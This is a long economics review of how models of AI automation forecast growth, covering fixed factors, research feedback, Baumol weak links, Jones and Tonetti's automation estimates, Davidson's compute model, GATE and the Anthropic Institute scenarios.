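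The table shows how quickly output growth slows if the investment share stays at 56%, depreciation stays at 10%, and technology doesn't improve.

| Income share of fixed factors | At full automation | After 15 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 16.2% | 11.1% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 7.3% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 12.6% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

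If a fixed factor had a 10% share, 18% would overestimate growth moderately in the first few years of full automation and by a lot after several decades. With a 30% share, growth would fall below 5% within 15 years.

Technological progress can keep growth going by getting more output from the same land and minerals. By the hyperbolic rule from the previous section, if technology improves by 1% a year, growth eventually settles at 10% a year when the fixed share is 10%, and at 3.3% a year when it is 30%.

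These figures rely on Cobb-Douglas production, in which the fixed factor's share of income never changes. If machines were poor substitutes for energy or minerals, that share would rise as machines became plentiful, and growth would slow sooner. But owners of scarce resources would earn more, which would encourage exploration, recycling and the search for alternatives.

### When research is automated too

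The AK formula gives a constant growth rate only if output per unit of capital stays constant, and even ordinary technological progress would raise it. If output per unit of capital started at 0.5 and rose by 1% a year, with 56% of output invested and 10% depreciation, output growth would rise from 19% to 23.5% in 15 years. If machines also did the research, technology could improve faster as the economy grew. Latham-Proença cites 2026 work by Davidson and colleagues on this feedback and accepts that, if it is strong enough, growth would keep rising and a model shouldn't assume that it settles at a constant rate.

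Korinek and Suh analyse this possibility by giving research its own list of tasks. Machines do a share f of production tasks and a share f_R of research tasks. With a fixed number of workers and researchers, output is proportional to A × K^f, and the yearly improvement in technology is proportional to A^θ × K^(f_R). The parameter θ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. At θ = 0, the same research effort always adds the same amount to A. If θ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder.

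More capital leads to more research, better technology raises output, and part of the additional output becomes new capital. To find out whether this loop speeds up growth, let capital grow at rate k and technology at rate z. Two conditions have to hold for both rates to stay constant:

- For capital, z = (1 − f) × k. Technology has to improve just fast enough to offset the diminishing returns to capital.
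- For technology, f_R × k = (1 − θ) × z. Research capital has to grow just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of discovery.

Combining them gives f_R = (1 − f)(1 − θ). If f_R is larger than this, each round of growth makes the next one faster, and the growth rate rises without limit:

f_R > (1 − f) × (1 − θ).

In the model, output becomes infinite within a finite time, which economists call explosive growth. Aghion and colleagues suggested this result, and Trammell and Korinek proved it. No real economy could produce an infinite amount, so the result means that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

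The table gives the share of research tasks that machines would have to exceed for growth to become explosive.

| Automation share in production (f) | θ = 0 | θ = −1 | θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | impossible | impossible |
| 0.7 | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At an automation share of 0.4 in production, even fully automated research leads to an explosion only if θ is above about −0.67. People still do most of the work in the rest of the economy, so better technology leads to too little additional capital. When production is fully automated, any automation of research is enough to cause an explosion. Full automation and this model of research are therefore incompatible with a constant 18% growth rate.

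Growth may take years to become enormous after an economy crosses the threshold. Suppose machines do all production and research, capital doesn't wear out, and the economy invests 56% of its output. Suppose also that q starts at 0.5, technology improves by 1% a year at first, and θ is −2. Output then grows by 29% in the first year, almost 50% in year 10 and about 93% in year 15, and becomes infinite shortly after year 20. If technology kept improving by 1% a year regardless of how much capital went into research, growth in year 15 would be only about 34%. A constant growth rate would approximate either path reasonably well over the first few years.

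Growth can also explode when some inputs are fixed. If land and minerals receive 10% of income, full automation of production and research still satisfies the condition as long as θ is above −9. If they receive 30%, θ must be above about −2.3. This assumes that research needs no fixed inputs, which is plausible for mathematics but less so for experiments that use rare materials.

Korinek and Suh's result also depends on the simplifying assumptions that the investment share and the division of capital between research and production never change, and that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form in both. If research has weak links, such as clinical trials that nobody can speed up, more machines would help less than the condition implies.

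Hanson finds a similar threshold without modelling research. In one version of the model, technology improves and computers get cheaper as the economy gains experience in producing. Hanson sets the strength of these effects so that the economy initially doubles every 16 years, as before. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then shortens the doubling time to 13 months, and lowering it to 0.24 makes growth accelerate forever. In the version with fixed rates of progress, lowering the exponent to 0.241 only shortens the doubling time to 14 years.

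This extreme sensitivity is a reason to be cautious about the learning model. If moving 1% of output from people to computers could cause explosive growth, earlier waves of automation should probably have caused it already. Those earlier waves may have lacked the feedback Hanson assumes, or the feedback may weaken as the easiest improvements run out.

Data can create another feedback loop. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take over new ones. Growth becomes explosive once the model includes capital accumulation, while wages stagnate in the long run. Even when the economy moves towards full automation, the share of tasks left to humans declines slowly, as a power of time. If the share were proportional to 1/t, for example, it would halve between years 10 and 20, and again by year 40.

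## How the tasks left to people can hold growth down

The growth formulas in the last two sections mostly assume Cobb-Douglas production, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, equals one. Many growth economists think σ is well below one. If they are right, the essential tasks that people still do become weak links that limit output, and growth can stay near 2% a year even when machines do most of the work.

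### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that an industry with fast-rising productivity can shrink as a share of the economy. Its products get cheaper, and customers don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower prices. Spending shifts towards industries that improve slowly, such as nursing or live music, and overall growth slows towards their pace. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

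Suppose baking and delivery each account for half of a bread business's costs. Workers can switch between them, and productivity rises by 5% a year in baking but not at all in delivery. If σ is one, baking keeps its half of the costs and the business grows by 2.5% a year forever. If σ is 0.5, baking's share falls to 38% after 20 years, which lowers growth to 1.9% a year. After 100 years, the share is 8% and growth is 0.4%.

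Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to automation, with machine tasks in the place of baking and human tasks in the place of delivery. If productivity is the same across all the tasks on each side, output is

Y = [f × (K/f)^ρ + (1 − f) × (AL/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The earlier economy, with 400 units of capital, 100 of effective labour and an automation share of 0.4, produces 250 units of output at σ = 0.5, rather than the 341 it produces under Cobb-Douglas. Doubling the number of machines raises output by only 5%, compared with 32% under Cobb-Douglas, and even an unlimited number would raise it only to 278. At σ = 0.5, capital's share of income falls from 10% to 5% when the machines double.

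Automating more tasks has the opposite effect. Raising f from 0.4 to 0.5 increases output from 250 to 320 and capital's share from 10% to 20%, because the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. The two forces can balance. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, and workers don't get better at the tasks they keep, long-run growth is

g = x / (1 − σ).

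At σ = 0.3, growth of 2% a year requires machines to take over 1.4% of the remaining tasks each year. The automation share approaches 100%, but growth never speeds up. This fits the stable growth of the 20th century much better than the simple hyperbolic rule does.

The spread of automation to new tasks and the Baumol effect may not balance. In the data-driven model of Farboodi and colleagues, the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and capital's share of income rises.

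Computers provide some evidence that σ is below one. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. But the share of US business income that goes to computers and related equipment has fallen to 3.0%, after rising from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s. Prices fell faster than use grew, as they would if computing were a poor substitute for everything else.

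### The gain from automating some tasks perfectly

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at a group of tasks that makes up a share s of all costs, while output of every other task stays the same. In the production function above, Y^ρ is a sum with one term for each group of tasks. In a competitive economy, each group's share of that sum equals its share of costs, so the first group contributes s × Y^ρ and the other tasks contribute (1 − s) × Y^ρ.

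When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as the output of the perfected tasks goes to infinity. What remains is (new Y)^ρ = (1 − s) × Y^ρ, or

new Y / Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. At σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2%, and at σ = 0.3 by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of all pay, or a third of GDP. Automating that work perfectly would raise GDP by about 19% at σ = 0.3 (they give 18%). The table shows how much each gain depends on σ.

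| Elasticity (σ) | Software (2% of costs) | Cognitive work (33%) | Nearly everything (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

*Output after perfect automation, as a multiple of output before.*

These are one-off gains. Spread over 15 years, the 19% from cognitive work would add a little over one percentage point to annual growth.

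The formula also leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If cognitive workers, who are half the workforce in this example, all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. The 48% figure is optimistic, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician, but 19% is too low for any period long enough for people to change jobs. The formula also doesn't count any new technology that automated researchers might invent.

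Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which they regard as an upper bound on σ because firms can also respond to prices by automating. A review of many such estimates found a mean of 0.3, while two recent papers found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.5 in January 2026, which puts the gain from automating cognitive work at 50%, and to 0.3 in March.

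Charles Jones's later work seems to use a still lower σ. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation from Jones's article in which replacing all cognitive labour, this time half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by 19%. This implies a σ of 0.2. Jones began paid work at Anthropic at the end of June 2026, after finishing the article.

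### Measuring seven decades of automation

No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and compiles a report. They asked it to list 100 to 150 tasks that had been essential to an industry throughout the period and that people could in principle do, such as installing windshields in a car factory. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did in years about a decade apart, and averaged the answers with equal weights.

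In US private business as a whole, the automation share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and that pace changed little. The rate was over 4% in the computer industry and 1.6% in retail.

Jones and Tonetti combine these rates with official productivity data. Between 1950 and 2023, the productivity of labour, adjusted for changes in its share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. At σ = 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points, so almost none of the growth came from people getting better at their tasks. Machines must therefore account for most of the 1.2% yearly growth in total factor productivity. Since capital received only 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The gap is at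 least 3.2 points in every industry studied and 9.5 in computers.

Better machines would have added little to growth without more automation. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines improved at their actual rate, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%. This is an extreme case of the cost disease, because machines would have become very good at a fixed set of tasks that hardly limited output any more.

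The automation rate is the weak point, because ChatGPT has to estimate how much of a task machines did in 1957, often without any data. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The printed instructions for the car industry refer to the fraction of farms that have automated each task, evidently a leftover from the agriculture version.

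If the true automation rate were half as high, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in software it would be negative. These are lower bounds, so machines could still have improved much faster than people, but we could no longer infer this from the data. The calculation also assumes that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard tends to be easier for machines.

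### Two simulated futures

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a research feedback loop like Korinek and Suh's, except that new ideas also let machines take over more tasks. They run the model first assuming that machines throughout the economy keep improving at the rate they have in private business since 1950, and then assuming that they improve as fast as machines in the computer industry.

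If past trends continue, economic growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. At the computer industry's pace, growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people still have to do some essential tasks. Real US growth stayed near 2% in the early 2020s, so the economy hasn't followed the faster path so far.

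Each simulation has three possible endings. Machines may take over every task within a finite time, in which case growth explodes. They may never be able to do the last 3% of tasks, in which case growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Or the share of tasks left to people may shrink towards zero without reaching it. If historical trends continue, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so early growth data would be no more useful than early automation data for predicting the share of tasks that machines can eventually do.

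The third ending is extremely sensitive to the inputs. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback loop in one number, Φ. Below one, long-run growth in income per person is

g = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ),

and above one, growth explodes. With population growing by 1% a year, their Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19%, although the economy takes well over a century to get near it. At 0.90 the figure would be 9%. In January, with different inputs, Φ was 1.40.

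The medium-term results have changed much less. Projected income in 2060 exceeded its trend by 19% in the January version and 13% in the March version. In slides from May, Jones put the gap at 15% and raised projected growth in the fast scenario to 13% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti released another version as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in November 2026.

Other economists expect growth between the two simulations. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

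### Why the log-linear mapping gives faster growth

Jones and Tonetti's data allow a rough historical test of Latham-Proença's log-linear mapping. If someone in 1950 had used the mapping with today's central inputs of 2% initial growth and 18% growth at full automation, it would have given the growth rates in the table for the automation shares that followed.

| Year | Automation share (f) | Newly automated share since 1950 (u) | Growth under the mapping | Capital's share of income |
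|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 0% | 2.0% | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 33% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 58% | 9.0% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 72% | 11.4% | 42% |

US income per person grew by about 2% a year on average. The models' predictions for future growth also differ. If machines keep taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, the automation share reaches about 92% by 2075, which is 59% of the way from its 2023 level to full automation. The mapping gives growth of about 9% at that point, but Jones and Tonetti's simulation gives 2.5%.

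The historical test is somewhat unfair, because Latham-Proença designed the mapping for a transition of about 15 years, which is too short for diminishing returns to take full effect. But the last column shows a deeper problem. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, capital's share of income equals the automation share, so it should have risen from 33% to 81%, but it rose by only seven points. Either ChatGPT greatly overestimated automation, or σ is below one.

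Capital's share matters because it determines how strongly better machines raise growth. If that share, s_K, is stable, output per worker grows in the long run at

g = human improvement + s_K/(1 − s_K) × machine improvement.

This is the hyperbolic rule with capital's share of income, s_K, in place of f. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, the multiplier s_K/(1 − s_K) rises without limit as automation nears completion. In the third ending of Jones and Tonetti's simulation, s_K settles at about 36%, so the multiplier stays at 0.56 however many tasks machines do. If people and machines improve at their historical rates of 0.5% and 4.1% a year, growth is 2.8% a year.

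Weak links therefore don't rule out rapid growth. If machines for every kind of work improved fast enough to halve their cost relative to people's every three years, the same formula would give growth of about 14% a year. Much of the disagreement between the two models comes from how fast they assume machines improve. In Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario, machines improve less than a fifth as fast.

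### Tasks that machines may never take over

Automation could have a permanent ceiling for technical reasons. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as comforting a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. The economist Benjamin Jones, who has written with Aghion and Charles Jones, goes further in KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*, arguing that automation never takes over every task and inevitably creates new bottlenecks that only people can solve. His argument holds for past machines, each of which could do only a narrow range of work. It's less convincing for a future machine that could learn any task a person can, since it could learn to solve the new bottlenecks too.

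Customers' preferences could create a more durable ceiling. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts the growth of a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. A handmade gift, a live performance or a therapist's attention might qualify. Better robots can't automate such work, because a machine's perfect copy would be a different product. In the cost rule, the task's difficulty for machines is infinite. Imas added on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people are naturally scarce, so what only they can provide would stay scarce too.

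Imas compares this shift with the one that moved 40% of the American workforce from farms to factories and offices. As machines made food cheaper and people richer, families spent a smaller share of their income on food and more on other things. If AI makes most goods cheap, people may spend more on human company and care.

A single automation ceiling, such as Latham-Proença's f_max, can't represent this process because it fixes the fraction of tasks left to people but not how much customers spend on them. Suppose people keep 5% of tasks, which at first account for 5% of spending, and machine-made products then become 100 times cheaper relative to human ones. At σ = 0.5, human work would then account for about 34% of spending, though still only 5% of tasks.

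Rising incomes can shift demand toward human-made services even if prices don't. Suppose a family earns $50,000 and spends $5,000 of it on these services. If it spends 40% of any additional income on them, then at $200,000 it spends $65,000, or about a third of its income. With spending like this, growth in the leading economies would depend more and more on services that people can't produce much faster. The family would still have far more of everything else, so living standards could rise a lot even while GDP grew slowly.

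How much this matters for growth depends on σ. In Hanson's Cobb-Douglas model, giving human services an exponent of 0.05 lowered growth only from 45% to 31%. With σ below one, the same services would eventually pull growth down to the rate at which people become more productive. Imas doesn't show how large the relational sector would be. People say they value personal service but use cash machines and online shops when these are cheaper or quicker.

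### When people are no longer the weak link

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI developers' forecasts to weak links. Optimists often reply that estimates of σ come from economies in which people still do many essential tasks. They argue that these estimates measure how poorly machines make up for missing human work, and so are little help in predicting what happens in an economy that needs no human work.

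Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues, against Jones and Tonetti, that machines able to learn almost any task would break the long, slow trend of past automation. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show such a break. Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will match a typical person at general labour around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040.

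The two sides agree that full automation would speed up growth. Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth once machines do everything, and Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production alone would greatly speed up growth in a wide range of models. They disagree about whether machines will ever take over the last human tasks and, if so, how soon.

The tasks left to people also start to limit output less before that point. The table shows the highest output the economy could reach with unlimited machines on all automated tasks. It uses a σ of 0.3, starts from Jones and Tonetti's figures for 2023, and assumes that displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks and do them equally well.

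| Tasks left to people | Maximum output (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|
| 19% (2023 level) | 1.3 |
| 10% | 3.2 |
| 5% | 8.5 |
| 3% | 18 |
| 1% | 85 |
| None | no limit |

By this calculation, income could reach 3.7 times its starting level, as in Latham-Proença's central scenario, even with weak links and with people keeping 9% of all tasks forever. To reach that level in 15 years, machines would have to take over about 5% of the remaining human tasks each year, which is three times the historical rate and slightly above the computer industry's rate. In practice the rate would have to be higher, because no economy has unlimited machines and many workers couldn't switch tasks so easily.

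The reply is therefore a strong argument against the claim that weak links make rapid growth impossible, but it doesn't show that rapid growth will happen. To halve the number of human tasks in 15 years, machines would have to take over physical as well as office work at a pace that only a few industries have matched. *Bridging Distant Ideas* makes a similar point about speed in its 2026 review of growth models, citing work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

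Production without people would still have weak links. Bayesian Investor expects limits on energy to replace limits on human labour after 2030. If energy and land are as hard to replace as human work has been, their share of income will rise as machines multiply, and growth will slow much sooner than in the Cobb-Douglas calculations for fixed factors.

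## Other models that link automation to growth

Weak links explain only part of the disagreement about AI and growth. Models also measure automation differently, and its speed varies widely between them. When AI handles about 30% of tasks, growth is below 3% a year in one well-known model and above 20% in another.

### The static task formula

The simplest method ignores the path of automation and estimates its total effect over a fixed period, such as ten years:

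productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs.

Suppose AI could do half of an economy's tasks and using it is profitable for 40% of those, so it does 20% of all tasks. If it cuts labour costs on these tasks by 30%, and labour makes up 60% of their costs, each of these tasks becomes 18% cheaper. Total factor productivity then rises by 20% × 18%, or 3.6%.

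This formula, which multiplies the fall in a task's cost by the task's share of spending, relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes, the theorem holds at any elasticity of substitution (σ), so the formula doesn't need a value for σ.

Two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, use this formula, but their results differ by a factor of ten. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

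| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |
| Gain per year (percentage points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 10 |

Several inputs contribute to the gap. Replacing only Acemoglu's exposure figure with Aghion and Bunel's would give a ten-year gain of 2.0%. Also using their share of tasks worth automating would raise the gain to 4.3%, and using their cost saving as well would raise it to 6.4%.

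The share of tasks worth automating may be the hardest input to defend. Under the cost rule, it rises every year as machines get cheaper, but the formula uses one value for the whole decade. Roodman found that the cost of AI at a fixed test score was falling 13-fold a year. If that continues, a value that looks reasonable at the start could soon be far too low.

The formula also can't produce rapid growth, however much work AI takes over. If AI took on every task at Aghion and Bunel's cost saving, productivity would rise by 40% × 57%, or 23%, which is about two percentage points a year over a decade. The formula leaves out the extra machines that firms would build and any faster progress in research, which make growth accelerate in an AK economy. It therefore suits modest automation much better than a transition to full automation.

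GDP rises by more than productivity because firms invest more when returns rise. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, summarise Acemoglu's view that AI will raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years.

### Davidson's compute-based model

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) uses the resources that go into AI to forecast the path of automation. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, published it.

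In Davidson's model, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the effective computing power used in the largest training run so far. In a training run, an AI system learns from data, and researchers measure the run's size in FLOP, the number of basic calculations it takes. Effective computing power also accounts for better algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as many calculations to get the same result doubles effective computing power.

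The curve depends on two settings, the effective computing power needed to automate 20% of tasks and the amount needed to automate all of them. Davidson calls the distance between them the FLOP gap. If full automation needs 10,000 times as much computing power as 20% automation, the gap is four factors of ten. If the gap is narrow, AI moves quickly from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them.

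As AI does more work, the economy produces more and invests more in AI, which pays for larger training runs that automate further tasks. The length of the transition is therefore an output of the model.

Davidson assumed that a large enough training run would eventually automate everything. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* questioned this assumption, partly because laws can protect jobs that AI is able to do. For example, GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, but when the company DoNotPay planned to have it feed live instructions to a lawyer in court, several state bar associations threatened criminal charges. The paper reran Davidson's model with a permanent cap on the share of tasks that AI could automate.

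| Maximum share of tasks automated | First year with growth of at least 10% | Last such year | Peak growth of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | never | – | 6% a year |
| 40% | 2044 | 2049 | 12% |
| 60% | 2038 | 2048 | 23% |
| 80% | 2038 | 2052 | 44% |
| 90% | 2038 | 2072 | 60% |
| 95% | 2037 | 2084 | 71% |
| 99% | 2037 | 2100 | 81% |
| 100% (no cap) | 2037 | no end | 85% |

Automating the last 1% of tasks hardly affects peak growth, but it determines whether rapid growth ends. Every economy with a cap on automation eventually slows to the pace of its slowest-growing task, as the theory of weak links predicts. Before that, it can become much richer. With a 60% cap, growth stays at 10% or more for about ten years, which multiplies output at least 2.6-fold.

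In a second experiment, full automation remained possible, but some tasks needed far more computing power than the rest. When 30% of tasks needed up to a million times more, peak growth fell from 109% to 35% a year. The time from the first year of double-digit growth to full automation rose from 5 years to 12, and it reached 41 years when half of the tasks needed up to a billion times more computing power. In some runs, growth peaked before automation was complete.

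The general pattern is more reliable than any single figure. Without a cap or a long tail, the model's growth rate peaks at 85% in one experiment and 109% in the other. A larger group of hard tasks also doesn't always mean slower growth. When the hard tasks need up to 1,000 times more computing power, growth peaks at 56% if they make up 30% of all tasks and at 75% if they make up half. The model's starting point is also doubtful. It placed the automation of the first 1% of tasks several orders of magnitude beyond the AI of 2023, which could arguably already automate more than 1%.

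### GATE

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model that treats investment in more detail. Epoch AI's post *GATE* (2025) introduces the model, which anyone can run online. The technical paper, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), uses Davidson's FLOP gap but solves for computing power, automation and investment together.

In the model, a single decision-maker, called a social planner, aims to maximize the lifetime value of consumption. The planner divides world output between consumption and investment in AI chips, research into better chips or algorithms, and ordinary capital such as factories. Better algorithms improve every chip already in use, while better chip designs improve only new chips. The planner also divides the available computing power between training AI systems and running them.

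**From computing power to automation.** AI's share of tasks starts at f₀ and doesn't change until effective computing power, C, reaches a threshold, C_start. From there to C_full, where AI can do everything, the share is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start).

By default, C_full is 10^36.5 FLOP. Epoch AI took this figure from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated it partly from the computing power of the human brain, and treats anything from 10^33 to 10^41 as plausible. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the default threshold is 55% of the way from C_full down to that run, or about 10^30.6 FLOP.

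The gap is therefore about six tenfold increases in computing power, each of which automates another 17% of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the start. At 10^33.5 FLOP, AI can do about half of them. Developers can also make a system more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task. GATE treats 100 times more computing per task as equal to a tenfold larger training run, up to a limit of 100,000 times.

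Under this rule, the automated share follows an S-curve only if the growth rate of effective computing power changes. If effective computing power grew tenfold every year, the share would rise in a straight line for six years and then stop at 100%.

Once AI can do a task, the planner still needs enough chips to do it on a large scale. Matching one person's work for a year takes 10^15 calculations on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. Epoch AI estimates that the world had 10^28 calculations a year available for running AI at the start of 2025, which would replace only 10,000 people if all of them were used on the hardest task.

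AI and human labour combine with ordinary capital to produce output. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is about 0.61 by default, so the remaining human tasks are weak links. If AI did its share of tasks in unlimited amounts and people moved freely to the rest, the economy's effective labour would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ)).

The formula limits effective labour to 2.5 times its starting level when AI does 30% of tasks, and to 5.8 times when it does half. Because the limit is on the level of effective labour, not its growth rate, the maximum growth rate depends heavily on how fast automation happens. If AI took over 30% of tasks in 5 years, effective labour could grow by up to 20% a year, compared with 6% a year if it took 15 years.

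**Adjustment costs.** Chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised suppliers, so GATE makes rapid expansion expensive. If x is the amount of computing capacity added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, and V is what that stock would cost to buy in normal conditions, the default cost is

cost = V × [(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] / 8.

Adding 10% to the stock costs 1.3 times the normal price of the chips, adding 50% costs 3.8 times, and doubling it within a year costs ten times.

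Even with these costs, world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks, in the default simulation that Potlogea and Ho describe. Growth above 30% a year requires automating between 50% and 70% of tasks.

The default timing puts growth at 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They therefore added three obstacles: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors think there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and workers whose tasks are automated can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it still exceeds 30% around full automation.

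The investment figures are even harder to believe, because the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, roughly 30 times what five large technology companies were expected to invest in 2026. Potlogea and Ho point out that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward could justify enormous spending. But this argument assumes the planner knows full automation is possible. Limiting developers' rewards and making investors uncertain still leaves initial AI investment at about 15% of world output, down from 24%.

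This mismatch also casts doubt on the growth rates, because investment on that scale makes automation so fast in the simulation. The results support the narrower claim that, even with weak links, partial automation can cause very rapid growth if it happens within a few years.

In GATE, non-AI technology never improves, which makes projected growth too slow, and AI can replace people at physical tasks without robots, which makes projected growth too fast. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, the creation of new tasks for people, and competition between companies. Epoch AI recommends using it to study general patterns, not to make precise predictions.

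The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thinks many of its qualitative predictions might change if σ varied over time or between parts of the economy. AI that helps experienced workers today could replace or supervise them later. Golub also asks what would happen if software progress, which looks exponential now, turned out to be the early part of a logistic curve.

### The Anthropic Institute scenarios

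*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of the four models. It calculates how three assumed speeds of automation would affect growth, wages and unemployment in the United States up to 2030, but doesn't predict how fast automation will happen.

The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. The five authors are Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes Korinek and McCrory as economists at Anthropic. The paper states that its views are the authors' and not necessarily Anthropic's. Anthropic sells the technology the paper studies, but readers can test other assumptions in its online tool, *What will our economic future look like?*

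**How AI use spreads.** Korinek and colleagues distinguish the work that AI can affect from the work that people actually do with it. If AI can affect a share m of human work, weighted by pay, and people use AI for a fraction d of that work, then the share of human work done with AI is m × d.

Both m and d follow logistic curves. In mid-2026, m was about 14%, based on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, and d was about 10%, a rough estimate from surveys of firms. Multiplying the two gives the share of human work that involved AI, about 1.4%. The ceiling for m is 62%, the share of workers in cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work. The model assumes no rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030.

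At the modest scenario's pace, d would take about 25 years to go from 5% to 95%, compared with 11 or 12 years in the substantial scenario and about 8 in the extreme one.

| Scenario for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Human work done with AI (m × d) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
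| Fraction of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Fall in the cost of work done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Productivity above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
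| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

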